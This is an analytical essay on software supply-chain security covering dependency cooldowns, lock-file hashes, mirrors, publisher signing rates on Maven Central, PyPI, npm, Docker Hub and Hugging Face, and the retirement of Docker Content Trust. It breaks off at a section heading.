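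*package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) traces the problem to how language registries such as npm and PyPI work, making a package available worldwide within seconds of upload. Debian puts a new upload in its unstable branch first and usually moves it to the testing branch after 2 to 10 days. A cooldown gives users of npm or PyPI a similar delay.

Package managers adopted the idea quickly. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, added a cooldown setting in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, now waits three days by default but proposes security fixes immediately. Even a one-day wait would have kept out most of the malicious releases that *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructed.

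Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait to install new releases benefit at the expense of those who install first and discover the malware. This is partly true, but security firms can examine new releases during the delay without running them on production machines. A cooldown can't help if these firms miss the malware too.

### What a pinned hash proves

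A lock file is a list of the exact package versions a project uses, usually with a hash for each. The package manager writes it automatically, and developers store it with their code. On later installs, the package manager can compare each download with the recorded hash and reject a file that has changed, without anyone having to manage a key.

*The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared seven package managers and found that all except Gradle, for Java, record hashes. Of the 4,859 established GitHub projects it examined, 81.4% had stored a lock file with their code. The share was 99.7% for Go, which creates the file by default, and 0.9% for Gradle, whose users have to turn the feature on.

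A matching hash proves that a file is the same as the one first downloaded, but not who made it or whether that first download was good. If a developer first installs a copy with a backdoor, the lock file records that copy's hash, and every colleague who uses the lock file gets the same backdoor.

Go's designers recognised this limit in their own lock file, go.sum. *Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019), the plan for Go's checksum database, says that go.sum can authenticate later downloads of a package version but not the first. It compares this to SSH, which accepts a server's key on the first connection and warns the user if the key later changes. Developers have to trust a first download far more often than a first SSH connection, because they download new package versions more often than they connect to new servers. Go's announcement of its module mirror points out that a proxy could exploit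 this by sending malicious code to one chosen developer, whose go.sum would then record the wrong hash.

Package managers can also replace a pinned version without the developer noticing. Gamage and colleagues found that if a lock file conflicts with the project's list of requirements, the ordinary install commands of npm and pnpm silently choose new versions. Both tools have a strict mode that prevents this. Poetry, a Python package manager, stops with an error by default.

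Comparing hashes with other people is one way to protect the first download. snarky.ca's *How do you verify that PyPI can be trusted?* suggested having several independent services record the hashes of PyPI's files, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them to hide a change. Cox and Valsorda considered having three or five organisations vouch for each Go package, with a majority deciding. They rejected this because it would cost more and still wouldn't expose an attacker who had secretly taken over a majority.

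Go's designers chose a single public log over authors' signing keys, which they saw as new points of compromise. They defined a correct download as the same code everyone else gets.

This is the strongest design that relies on hashes without publishers' signatures, but it works only if the user's software compares the hashes correctly. OSV's *CVE-2026-42501* (May 2026) reported a flaw in Go's command-line tool that let a malicious proxy bypass the checksum database. A program that verifies signatures could have a similar bug.

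### Registry controls and the rest of the route

Kalu and Davis accept that signing can be redundant when a user downloads straight from a well-secured registry. They object that many files reach users through mirrors, company proxies or removable media, where the registry's controls don't apply, so the user needs a check that travels with the file.

Some users have little choice but to download packages from a mirror. The PyPI maintainer in the *PEP 458* discussion had heard of installations in China that took days without a local one. TLS could confirm that a user had reached the mirror, but in 2019 PyPI offered no way to check that the mirror's file matched the original on PyPI.

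Removing malware from the registry can also leave copies on its mirrors. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) explains that some mirroring tools, such as Bandersnatch, may not copy deletions. *IntelliRadar* (2024) reports that a scan of PyPI mirrors, including those of Tsinghua University and Tencent, had found more than 1,000 malicious packages by January 2024.

*Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) measured the same problem in Go, where attackers had copied legitimate packages and added malware. In one sample, 74 malicious repositories had disappeared from GitHub by June 2025, but Google's proxy still served the matching packages for all 74 in July. In a larger sample, the repositories for 1,586 malicious versions had disappeared by August, and at least 1,577 of those versions had been available from the proxy in July. This second result is weaker because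 some of the repositories may still have been on GitHub in July. After the researchers reported their findings, Google dealt with 1,377 malicious versions on the proxy.

These studies confirm that a registry's controls don't reach every copy of a package. They don't show that publishers' signatures would have helped, because attackers can sign their own packages, and a signature stays valid after the registry deletes the file.

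Kalu and Davis rate the need for signing by the number of parties involved. Their last category includes content-delivery networks (CDNs), whose servers keep copies of files close to users.

| Route | Parties | Single point of control or failure | Need for signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the publisher or a project site | 2 | No | None to optional |
| Through a central registry | 3 | Yes | Optional to important |
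| Through mirrors, CDNs or proxies | 4 | No | Important |

The ratings are judgements and depend heavily on assumptions. Kalu and Davis assume that users have secure connections to registries and that mirrors, caches and isolated networks may be insecure. Given those assumptions, the last route was bound to get the highest rating.

The number of parties is also a rough guide to risk. Large registries often deliver files through CDNs, so an ordinary download from one could belong in the last row. Edge (2015) likewise noted in *Protecting Python package downloads* that TLS was enough only if nobody had compromised PyPI, a mirror or a CDN server. However, a registry chooses its CDN and can set terms for it, but may know nothing about a company's cache.

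The first row looks too optimistic for public downloads. In 2016, attackers changed the download link on Linux Mint's own website. Kalu and Davis give direct downloads a low rating because they assume the two parties already know and trust each other. Strangers who download an operating system have no such relationship with its publisher, and a signature would have helped Linux Mint's users.

Another difficulty is that a hash can accompany a file just as a signature can, so a developer with a good lock file can safely accept the file from any mirror. Kalu and Davis reply that a hash doesn't identify the publisher, but their definition of signing includes hashes that a publisher issues through its own authenticated channel. Coghlan had proposed almost the same thing as an alternative to signing. Both sides therefore agree that users need a trustworthy hash, and differ mainly over whether the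 registry or the publisher should vouch for it.

### The same file by two routes

Suppose a publisher releases a harmless version 2.0 of a library, and a developer wants to install it. At home, the developer's installer downloads the file directly from the registry. At work, it downloads the file from the company's cache, which gets it from a public mirror. The table shows who could alter the file after its release without the installer detecting the change.

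| What the installer checks | At home | At work |
|---|---|---|
| A hash that arrives by the same route as the file | The registry | The registry, the mirror or the company cache |
| A hash fetched securely from the registry | The registry | The registry |
| A hash from a good copy, already in the lock file | Nobody | Nobody |
| The publisher's signature, with the expected signer known in advance | Only someone who can sign as the publisher | Only someone who can sign as the publisher |

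A signature adds no protection against tampering for a file whose hash is already in the lock file. It becomes useful when version 2.1 comes out and the developer has no hash for it. If the registry supplies a trustworthy hash, the mirror and cache can't alter the new version undetected either. The signature then adds protection only against the registry itself, and only if the developer learned the signer's identity from somewhere else.

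Company caches have weaknesses that attackers could exploit. GitHub Security Lab (2024) reported a flaw that let an attacker poison the cache of JFrog Artifactory, a product that companies use to store packages. JFrog fixed it that August. GitHub's *Attacks on Maven proxy repositories* notes that the Spring and Atlassian software projects also run public repositories on Artifactory. In the example, an attacker who controlled the cache could replace version 2.1 if its hash also came through the cache, but could not alter version 2.0 unnoticed once that version's hash was in the lock file.

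A registry, mirror or cache can withhold a new version or hide that it exists, even if every file is hashed and signed. This is why Debian and TUF put expiry dates on their signed indexes.

The case for a signature is stronger on an isolated network, where the installer can't get a hash from the registry. Staff can bring in a lock file for software they already use. For new software, they need a list of hashes from someone they trust or a signature they can check with a key they already have.

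A malicious publisher can pass every check in the table. Kalu and Davis suggest that AI coding agents could verify signatures before adding a package, and give the example of solana-py, a PyPI package that posed as the real solana library to steal cryptocurrency keys. But the attacker could have signed solana-py too. An agent that picked the wrong name would then have found a valid signature, and would have needed the identity of the real library's publisher to detect the mistake.

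## Do publishers sign when they need not?

Publishers' signatures can protect users from a registry break-in only if nearly all publishers sign, and most registries leave that choice to the publishers. Schorlemmer and colleagues measured how common signing was on four registries from 2015 to 2023. On Maven Central, which requires signatures, publishers signed 97.1% of the files they released in 2023. On the three registries that didn't require signatures, the share was 1.0% or less. Signing has since become more common on PyPI and npm, mostly because publishing tools began to sign by default.

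### Four registries in 2023

The researchers chose registries with different signing policies. Maven Central has required PGP signatures since 2005. PyPI accepted PGP signatures but stopped displaying them in March 2018 and began discarding new ones in May 2023. Docker Hub, the main registry for container images, made signing optional, but Docker's command-line program included a signing tool, Docker Content Trust. Hugging Face let publishers sign commits without recommending for or against it.

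The researchers studied only packages with at least five versions so they could follow publishers' habits over time. For Maven Central, they checked a random sample of about 50,000 packages, since downloading every file and signature would have used too much bandwidth. They looked up the public keys for the PGP signatures and checked each signature with GPG.

| Registry | Position on signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid, of those signed | Signed and valid |
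|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required | 97.1% of files | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% of image versions | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | Played down, then ended in May | 0.2% of files | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | None | 0.1% of commits | 23.9% | 0.015% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. On Maven Central, 0.971 × 0.729 = 0.708, so about 71% of files carried a valid signature. For Hugging Face, the raw counts are more exact than the rounded percentages. Publishers signed about 1,240 of about 2.02 million commits, and 296 of those signatures were valid, so about one commit in 6,800 carried a valid signature.

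The Hugging Face figures count commits, so the 296 valid signatures don't mean that publishers signed 296 models. A publisher might sign a commit that corrects a typo in a model's description but not the commit that adds the weights.

Docker Hub's score was perfect because Docker's tool checks each signature when creating it and won't upload a bad one. The researchers could therefore only record whether a signature existed.

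Maven Central's score may be too low. The researchers counted a signature as a failure if its key had expired by the time they checked, even if the publisher had signed while the key was still valid. Over the nine years, 23.0% of Maven Central's signatures failed for this reason, but publishers had made about five-sixths of those before the key expired. Counting these as valid would raise Maven Central's score for the period from 68.5% to roughly 88%. The other sixth were never valid, because the publisher signed with a key that had already expired.

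A rule can therefore produce signatures without making them useful. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, requires publishers there to sign, but its *Sigstore* (2022) says that signing adds a lot of complexity for them and that the value of the signatures "is not truly realized". It blames poor tools, weak key distribution and the lack of any chain of trust for developers.

### Rules, tools, news and habit

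Schorlemmer and colleagues could not randomly assign publishers to registries, so they studied what makes publishers sign with a quasi-experiment, which compares groups that already differ. They calculated each registry's daily signing rate and looked for a change within six months of an event. If PyPI changed its policy and the rate changed only there, the policy was the likely cause. News of a major attack should have changed the rate on several registries at once.

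The best evidence that signing rules work is the gap in signing rates between Maven Central and the other registries. Maven Central and PyPI used the same PGP system, so technology can't explain why publishers signed nearly everything on Maven Central and almost nothing on PyPI. The comparison assumes that publishers on different registries otherwise behave alike. The researchers doubt this for Hugging Face, where many publishers are academics with little reason to follow secure engineering practice. We also can't compare Maven Central's signing rates before and after its rule, because the data begin ten years after the rule took effect. Still, it's hard to think of another difference that could explain a gap of 96 percentage points.

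The evidence from policy changes is weaker. PyPI's signing rate fell significantly after it stopped displaying signatures, while Maven Central's didn't change significantly. But Docker Hub's rate also changed significantly at the same time, and PyPI's web pages can hardly have influenced people who publish container images. The effect on Docker Hub was smaller (0.149, against 0.228 on PyPI), but it suggests that ordinary drift in signing rates can produce a significant result.

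In September 2019, a Docker Hub update gave more prominence to image versions and security scans. Signing rose from the start of 2020, and the researchers suggest that the update encouraged this, although the update wasn't about signatures. The rise didn't last, and in 2023 publishers signed 1.0% of image versions, compared with 2.5% over the whole period.

Docker's signing tool prevented mistakes, but it didn't lead many people to sign. Before 2020, Docker Hub had a lower signing rate than PyPI, where publishers had to manage PGP keys themselves.

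News of attacks seems to have made little difference to signing rates. A break-in at Docker Hub in April 2019 forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020 was one of the largest software supply-chain attacks ever and led to new government rules. Neither was followed by a change in signing rates that met the study's strict 1% threshold for significance. At the more common 5% threshold, the changes at Docker Hub after both attacks and at Maven Central after SolarWinds would have counted as significant, but they were small.

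Publishers who had signed a package once were far more likely to sign it again.

| Registry | Chance that any release has a signature | Chance if an earlier release of the same package had one |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 94.14% | 96.00% |
| Docker Hub | 2.47% | 88.30% |
| PyPI | 1.25% | 42.60% |
| Hugging Face (commits) | 0.07% | 15.10% |

Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that starting to sign is the hard part. This is plausible because a publisher has to learn the tools and create a key only once. But publishers who care about security are more likely both to start signing and to continue, so the table doesn't show that a reluctant publisher would keep signing after the first time.

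Later work confirms that projects with signed releases differ from the rest. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild packages from their public source code and match the published files. Even when they ignored provenance records, they succeeded more often with packages that had them. The difference ranged from 16.5 percentage points on RubyGems to 39.9 on PyPI. Projects that adopt provenance evidently have more orderly release practices.

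### Uptake since 2023

PyPI reported more than 20,000 published attestations when it announced the feature to all projects in November 2024. A year later, it reported that 17% of the past year's uploads included one (PyPI, 2025). Publishers added more than 3.9 million files in 2025, so this comes to roughly 660,000 files. By comparison, Schorlemmer and colleagues found the older PGP signatures on only 1.2% of the PyPI files from 2015 to 2023 that they examined. PyPI checks attestations at upload, so they don't have the quality problems of the old signatures.

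Most of these publishers probably never made a separate decision to sign, because signing was the default, which Sigstore credited for the early uptake. Trusted publishing accounted for a little over 20% of uploads in 2025. Since PyPI accepts attestations only from a project's trusted publishers, roughly four in five of those uploads must have carried an attestation. More than 50,000 projects had chosen trusted publishing, but it has the separate benefit of freeing them from managing upload tokens.

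A default works only for people who use the tool that has it. uv, a popular Python package manager, has its own upload command. Version 0.9.12, released on 24 November 2025, began uploading attestations along with packages, according to the release notes in *pypi uv 0.9.12* (2025). But the command doesn't create them. According to uv's documentation, publishers need to create them separately beforehand, and some other registries may reject uploads that include them. Publishers who switch from the standard workflow to uv therefore have to set up a step that used to be automatic.

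uv's developers later merged a change whose title appears in CodSpeed's *Disable PEP 740 attestations for PyPI publishing*. The title gives no reason, and it may refer only to how the project releases uv itself. It isn't good evidence that the tool switched attestations off for its users.

Until July 2025, npm publishers got provenance only if they requested it. GitHub then made it automatic for trusted publishing. *A Difference Without a Distinction* has the best recent figures for npm and several other registries, from samples collected in September and October 2026. The table also includes PyPI's own count.

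| Registry | Type of signature | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Provenance | 51.4% | Popular packages |
| npm | Provenance | 25.9% | Randomly chosen packages |
| PyPI | Attestation | 40% | Packages with one on any release |
| PyPI | Attestation | 17% | All uploads in 2025 |
| RubyGems | Sigstore | 5.9% | Releases |
| Maven Central | Sigstore | 0.1% | Releases |
| Maven Central | PGP | 99% | Packages with one on any release |

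All the rows except PyPI's own count describe packages that had at least four releases in about two and a half years. In one sample, only half of the popular candidates and 14% of the random ones met this condition. Packages with no release since attestations became available can't have an attestation, so the shares for whole registries are much lower. Solarin and colleagues checked the latest release of each package on crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems, and found that only 2.0% to 6.6% had provenance, depending on the registry. On RubyGems, that was 1,799 packages.

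Trail of Bits' website *Are we PEP 740 yet?* tracks the 360 most-downloaded packages on PyPI. Among those without attestations, it distinguishes packages last released before attestations existed, packages whose source code is on a service that can't yet produce them, and packages that could have them but don't. Only the last group is much evidence of whether publishers are willing to sign.

Maven Central provides a cleaner comparison than the quasi-experiment, because the same publishers face a compulsory signature and an optional one. In January 2025, it began to check optional Sigstore signatures. Sonatype's *Sigstore signature validation via portal* (2025) said that PGP signatures would remain compulsory and that the company was monitoring how many publishers adopted Sigstore. In the 2026 samples, 99% of packages had a PGP signature, but only 0.1% of releases had a Sigstore signature.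 The comparison is a little unfair to Sigstore, since publishers who must already sign with PGP gain less from a second signature. Even so, Sigstore's ease of use was not enough to get most publishers to add it voluntarily.

Publishers also tend to keep signing under the new systems. *A Difference Without a Distinction* found that 19 of 188 packages, or 10.1%, had a stable release without provenance or an attestation after an earlier release that had one. Much of this persistence may be because signing is the default, so continuing takes no effort.

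An optional signature is also the first thing publishers drop when the tools break. In October 2025, a fault in RubyGems made uploads with attestations fail. *Gem pushes with attestation failing* records the operators' advice on 17 October that users change their workflows to retry without attestations. The fault lasted until 27 October. If RubyGems had required attestations, it would have had to suspend the rule or stop publishers from releasing anything.

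### Commits that GitHub signs automatically

Git, the program that records commits, lets developers enter any name and email address, so an attacker can make a commit that appears to come from someone else. A signature can expose the impersonation. GitHub automatically signs commits that developers make through its website, but developers who work on their own computers have to set up signing themselves. Comparing the two kinds of commits makes the effect of a default easy to see.

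In *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, Sharma and Kancherla (2025) collected 869,437 commits made to 60 popular projects between April 2020 and December 2024. Of these, 33.27% had a correct signature. The researchers then removed commits made by bots or through GitHub's website, leaving 399,520 that developers had made themselves. Only 9.65% of those had a correct signature, compared with 53% of the removed commits. Of the 4,320 commits with valid signatures in the repository of React, a web library from Facebook, developers had signed only two on their own machines.

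Developers correctly signed 28.35% of their own commits in security projects, 12.77% in web development, 5.95% in databases and 2.55% in machine learning. The 15 machine-learning projects included TensorFlow, PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers library. The share of developers who had signed anything was also higher in security (18.5%) than in machine learning (4.8%), so a few prolific signers can't explain the gap. Because all of these developers used the same signing system, the low rate on Hugging Face may have as much to do with habits in machine learning as with how the hub handles signatures.

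In April 2021, GitHub began displaying badges that show whether a commit's signature is valid. Signing then increased in all four groups, but by 2023 it was falling again in every group except databases. Signing on Docker Hub also rose only temporarily after its 2019 update. Displaying more information may give publishers a reason to sign, but neither case suggests that the effect lasts.

Sharma and Kancherla suggest several reasons why so few developers sign. A developer has to create a key pair, give GitHub the public key, configure Git, and repeat the process on each new computer. GitHub Desktop, GitHub's own program for managing commits, doesn't help with the set-up. Few developers may even know about signing, since neither GitHub nor most projects press them to do it. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers examined commits and software and didn't ask the developers.

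### What practitioners say

For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2025), Kalu, Singla and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations about signing in general. The practitioners described technical, organisational and human obstacles to signing, and disagreed about how much it matters. They also said that major attacks, new standards and regulations had done little to make their organisations adopt it.

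These interviewees should have been easier to persuade than most publishers, because they all worked for companies with security products or on their own company's security team. The researchers first approached the organising committee of KubeCon, a cloud-software conference, because one researcher was a member, and found the other interviewees through industry contacts and recommendations. If signing divides opinion even in this group, lack of knowledge can't be the only reason other publishers don't sign.

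The finding about attacks matches the results from the four registries, though the two studies aren't fully independent. They share several researchers, and the interviews used the earlier study's definition of a relevant event. The interviews also let practitioners say what had influenced their organisations' decisions, which signing rates can't show.

Kalu and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of publicly reported supply-chain attacks between 2010 and 2021 exploited missing or faulty signing, yet attacks have little effect on whether publishers sign. This may be because a publisher who signs does all the work, while most of the benefit goes to users, and only to those who check signatures. A registry, however, can have thousands of its packages harmed by one attack, and it can change the rules for every publisher. After the Shai-Hulud worm, for example, GitHub limited npm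 tokens, which pushed publishers towards trusted publishing and its automatic provenance. Many publishers may therefore have started signing because of the attack without being convinced that signing was worth the effort.

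## Does anyone check when checking is optional?

Container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, offer the clearest record of what happens when users have to turn on signature checks themselves. Docker's command-line program has been able to check signatures on the images it downloads since 2015, but ten years later fewer than one in 2,000 downloads from Docker Hub used the feature.

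### Docker Content Trust

Docker introduced the feature, called Content Trust, on 12 August 2015. Docker's security lead, Diogo Mónica, said that people were updating containers millions of times a day with no standard way to tell whether the software was authentic (Kerner, 2015, *Docker 1.8 Improves Container Security With Content Trust*).

Content Trust lets publishers sign tags, which are readable labels such as mongo:3.1.6. A publisher can move a tag to a different image at any time, but a digest always refers to the same content. A publisher who signs a tag vouches for the digest it should lead to. The registry stores the image, and a separate Notary server stores the signatures. InfoQ (2015) reported that Notary was based on The Update Framework (TUF), which divides signing among several keys.

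Docker's *Manage keys for content trust* lists five kinds of key.

| Key | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The publisher, preferably offline | Anchors trust in the publisher's repositories |
| Repository, or targets | The publisher | Signs the tags in one repository |
| Snapshot | The signing server, by default | Signs the current set of tags, so an attacker can't combine tags from different dates |
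| Timestamp | The signing server | Shows that the information is current |
| Delegation (optional) | Other people the publisher appoints | Signs tags without the repository key |

Docker's program created the first four automatically when a publisher first uploaded an image with Content Trust on. The publisher then had to protect and back up two of them. A lost root key could not be recovered. If a publisher lost a key, everyone who had used the repository's signed tags got a warning of "potential malicious behavior" when they next tried to download from it, and each of them had to fix the problem by hand.

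Docker's program checked signatures only if users set the environment variable DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST to 1. Otherwise, it never contacted Notary and downloaded whatever the registry held under the requested tag, such as someimage:latest. When the variable was set, the program looked for a signed entry for the tag and downloaded the image named there, or stopped with an error if there was no entry. According to Docker's documentation, the same rule applied when users built or ran images. Even with the variable set, users could download an unsigned image by giving its exact digest.

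The two settings could deliver different software under the same name. If a publisher signed one version of someimage:latest and later uploaded an unsigned one, users who checked signatures received the older, signed version. Content Trust could therefore guarantee only the latest signed image, although Mónica told Kerner that it guaranteed an up-to-date one.

Mónica also said that Docker planned to turn the check on by default in a later release, after seeing how people used it. Docker never did, probably in part because the check would have blocked most of Docker Hub. Schorlemmer and colleagues found signatures on only 2.5% of image versions there from 2015 to 2023. Publishers had little reason to sign while few users checked, and users who did check could use only a small part of the registry.

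*A Scalable, Trustworthy Infrastructure for Collaborative Container Repositories* (2018) attributed the feature's limited usefulness to its being off by default and to its complex key management. The paper's example of that complexity, regular re-signing with the timestamp key, is weak because the server did the re-signing. The consequences of losing a root key are better evidence that key management was complex.

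### How Content Trust ended

Docker (2025) announced on 29 July 2025 that it would begin retiring Content Trust. Nobody was actively maintaining the Notary code any more, and fewer than 0.05% of image downloads from Docker Hub used the feature.

That figure comes from the end of the feature's life. Docker says use had fallen significantly in recent years, so the peak was higher, though Docker doesn't say how high. The figure also counts downloads rather than users, and one busy build server can make thousands of downloads. But a shortage of signatures can't fully explain why the figure is so low. Docker signed its own official images, which include many of the most popular on the registry, so users could have checked those throughout.

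The certificates for the official images began to expire on 8 August 2025, ten days after the announcement. Docker could have issued new ones, but its program saved a copy of each certificate on the user's machine and never replaced it. Existing users would still have had the expired copies, and Docker called rotation "impractical".

After the expiry, downloads of official images began to fail, but only for people who had turned checking on. van Stijn's *trust*, a change to Docker's program, added a warning that the service was being retired and showed the error that followed the warning, "could not validate the path to a trusted root". A user could easily take that error for a sign of tampering. Docker advised users to unset the variable, which turned off the check.

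In June 2026 Docker published a timetable for closing the whole Content Trust service. Docker told readers who had never turned it on that they could stop reading the announcement. It scheduled four-hour outages in July and August, first for signing and then for checking, so that organisations still using Content Trust would notice before the final shutdown, set for 8 December 2026.

For everyone else, the quickest fix was again to disable checking. Docker acknowledged that tags are then no longer verified and suggested requesting images by digest, which specifies the exact content but doesn't prove who published it. Docker also can't replace other publishers' signatures, so users who relied on them have to ask each publisher whether it plans to sign with a newer tool.

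### Cosign and Notation

Docker recommends two replacements. Cosign is part of Sigstore and uses its short-lived certificates. Notation, from the project that succeeded the original Notary, uses conventional certificates. Both store the signature in the registry beside the image, so nobody has to run a separate signature server. Datadog's *Secure Your Container Images With Signature Verification* explains that the stored signature refers to its image, so the software that starts a container can fetch the signature and have it checked first.

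| | Content Trust | Cosign | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the publisher protects | A root key and repository keys | An account or build workflow | A signing key with a certificate |
| Where the signature is | A separate Notary server | The registry | The registry |
| What the user has to decide | Whether to turn checking on | Which identity to expect, and who vouches for it | Which certificates and signers to trust |
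| What runs the check | Docker's own program | A separate program or a cluster's policy | A separate program or a cluster's policy |

Cosign removes the publisher's biggest burden, the long-lived key. Notation keeps it but suits companies that already manage certificates. Both require more work from an individual user than Content Trust, which checked every tagged download once the user turned on one setting. Users of the newer tools have to specify whose signatures they will accept. Neither tool's signature alone can show that a newer image exists, which Notary's timestamp key was meant to do.

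Signing after upload also means that a release can fail between the two steps. Mikhalev (2026), in *Docker Hub Immutable Tags*, describes a release in which Docker Hub accepted an image's version tags but refused another tag because the repository didn't allow existing tags to change. The automated release stopped before the signing step, so the image was public but never signed. A user who didn't check signatures would have seen an ordinary release.

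Docker also suggests switching to its Hardened Images, which come with signatures and provenance, and says this guarantees the integrity checks that Content Trust users relied on. That goes too far, since the user's software still has to verify the signatures. Docker makes this point about signing in general in the same notice, calling signing "only half the story" and advising organisations to block unsigned images from their production systems.

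### Clusters that reject unsigned images

Large organisations often run containers with Kubernetes, which manages them across a group of machines called a cluster. Every normal request to start a container goes through the cluster's admission controller, which can accept or reject it. An administrator can write a policy that names the accepted signers and the images they may sign. The controller then looks up each image's signature and rejects the request unless an accepted signer signed the image.

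Attested Delivery's *Enforce at Admission, Not by Convention* calls this the "choke point" because the policy applies whether an automated pipeline or a person makes the request. Developers don't have to configure anything on their machines. If Mikhalev's unsigned image had reached a cluster with such a policy, the controller would have rejected it.

Kyverno, a policy tool for Kubernetes, can check Cosign signatures. Its dedicated policy type for validating images became stable in version 1.17, released on 2 February 2026. Docker recommends using Ratify and Gatekeeper together to check Notation signatures. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) presents a working example of the whole chain. Build workflows on GitHub and GitLab signed images under their own identities, and the cluster checked the signer and the proof from the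 transparency log before running any image. The example shows that the parts work together, but it isn't evidence that many organisations use them this way.

The program that runs containers can also enforce signatures. *Comparing Security and Efficiency of WebAssembly and Linux Containers* (2024) examined CRI-O, which runs containers in OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. In the test scenario, an attacker stole a vendor's Docker Hub password, replaced an image with a malicious one, and waited for the cluster to deploy it again. With its signature policy on, CRI-O refuses to save or run an image if it can't find the vendor's GPG signature. The attacker can't make that signature with the stolen password, as long as the vendor keeps the signing key elsewhere.

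The same paper warns that compulsory checks add new points of failure. For example, Docker says that shutting down Content Trust will affect Kubernetes admission policies that check for its signatures. An organisation that enforces signatures has to keep its certificates, policies and signing services working, or it can't deploy its own software.

Enforcement also depends on the checking program working correctly. *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Podman, an alternative to Docker, fixed a flaw that let malicious images bypass its digest and signature checks.

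### How many organisations enforce signatures

Red Hat's *The state of cloud-native security* (2026) surveyed 600 IT professionals at companies with at least 100 employees in August and September 2025. 49% said they used container image signing and verification, compared with 74% for identity and access management. But the report combines signing and verification in one figure, so a respondent whose company signs its images but never checks them might have answered yes.

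A second survey suggests that much of this use is partial. DigiCert's *The State of Software Supply Chain Security* (2026) asked 222 IT and security professionals whether they signed container images before deploying them to production.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Always | 12% |
| Sometimes | 32% |
| Planning to start within six months | 25% |
| Never, with no immediate plans | 14% |
| Not sure | 17% |

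The first two rows add up to 44% who sign at least some images, close to Red Hat's 49%. The surveys covered different groups, and both companies sell products in this area, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

Neither survey reports how many organisations block unsigned images, but DigiCert's answers suggest an upper limit. A company that signs only some of its images can't reject every unsigned one without blocking its own, so at most about 12% of these respondents could have enforced signatures on everything they deployed, though others may have done so in particular clusters. DigiCert also reports that 89% lacked a formal, enforced policy on code signing. Probably only about one organisation in ten, and perhaps fewer, fully enforces signatures.

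Interviews show that signing can be far more common than checking. All 18 security practitioners whom Kalu and colleagues interviewed said their organisations signed their final products. Fourteen said they also signed the output of their builds, but only two, both from the same organisation, said anyone verified those signatures before deployment. Four described rigorous checks of signatures on source code before a build. One practitioner thought everybody on the team signed their commits but said nobody really verified them: "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen."

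Checks on other people's software were just as rare. Only three practitioners reported verifying signatures on third-party components, mostly commercial ones. The others relied on methods such as scanning code for vulnerabilities, rebuilding components from source, or keeping internal copies. Many said that open-source projects rarely sign their releases, and that knowing who signed a release doesn't show that the signer is trustworthy.

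### What language installers check

Developers who install packages for a programming language get some automatic checks, but seldom of who published the package.

| Installer | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| APT (Debian) | The signature on the index, then each file's hash | Nothing, for the default repositories |
| Go | The hash of each public package, against a public log | Nothing, but Go has no publishers' signatures to check |
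| npm | The hash in the registry's record or the lock file | The registry's signatures and publishers' provenance |
| pip | The hash that PyPI lists | Publishers' attestations |
| uv | The hash in its lock file | Publishers' attestations |

npm users can check signatures and provenance with the separate `npm audit signatures` command, and pnpm offers a policy that can refuse a release with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier ones. Making npm check the registry's signature automatically would help less than it might seem. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, points out that a thief who uploads with a stolen token gets the same signature as the real publisher. Debian and Fedora build packages themselves from source that approved packagers upload, so their signatures carry more information.

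Python came closest to checking publishers automatically with a pip plug-in that Trail of Bits planned. William Woodruff, posting as woodruffw (2024), opened the discussion in June 2024 in *A plugin/extension architecture for pip*. In October, facutuesca (2024) submitted a first version, in which pip would call the plug-in at set points, such as before downloading a file.

Part of the reason for a plug-in was that pip bundles the libraries it needs and can bundle only pure Python ones, while Sigstore's Python library depends on compiled code. uv is written in Rust and can't use a Python library. A developer who wanted uv to check attestations by default said in *Ideas for client side package provenance checks* that no stable Rust version of Sigstore existed.

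Another participant in that discussion disliked the plug-in approach. Other installers would have to support the same interface, and it wasn't clear what would stop one package from installing a plug-in that overrode another. The participant preferred to put the checking code into Python itself, where every installer could use it.

The plug-in system still hasn't shipped, and neither pip nor uv checks publishers' identities before installing, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*. Part of the longer-term plan has survived in pylock.toml, a standard Python lock file that can record each package's publisher as well as its hash. For version 26.0 of the package packaging, for example, it can record that the file came from the publish.yml workflow in the pypa/packaging repository.

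Software could compare this record with PyPI's before each installation. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* says this would take little code, but until somebody writes it, developers have to look for a missing or suspicious publisher when they review changes to the lock file. This check also depends on people noticing a problem, in a file that may list hundreds of packages, and to notice a missing publisher they have to know that one was listed before.

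Developers can already run a separate program to verify attestations, but it's hard to be sure that the files it checks are the ones that get installed. One such tool on PyPI comes with a warning that pip may work out the required packages again after the check and install a slightly different set. An installer with a built-in check could avoid this problem by verifying the files it was about to install.

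In November 2026, PyPI (2026) added a security tab to its project pages, with warnings when a project's provenance is incomplete, inconsistent, changed or no longer present. This should help people who are choosing a package or investigating a suspicious one. But Stufft estimates that installers and similar programs make almost all of PyPI's downloads, and they don't read the project pages.

Advice to Python developers now focuses on checks that the installer can already run. *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* (Schütze, 2026), written for uv's maker, Astral, recommends recording the hash of every file. A version number alone is not enough, because PyPI lets publishers add files to a release for up to 14 days.

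### Whether opt-in checking always fails

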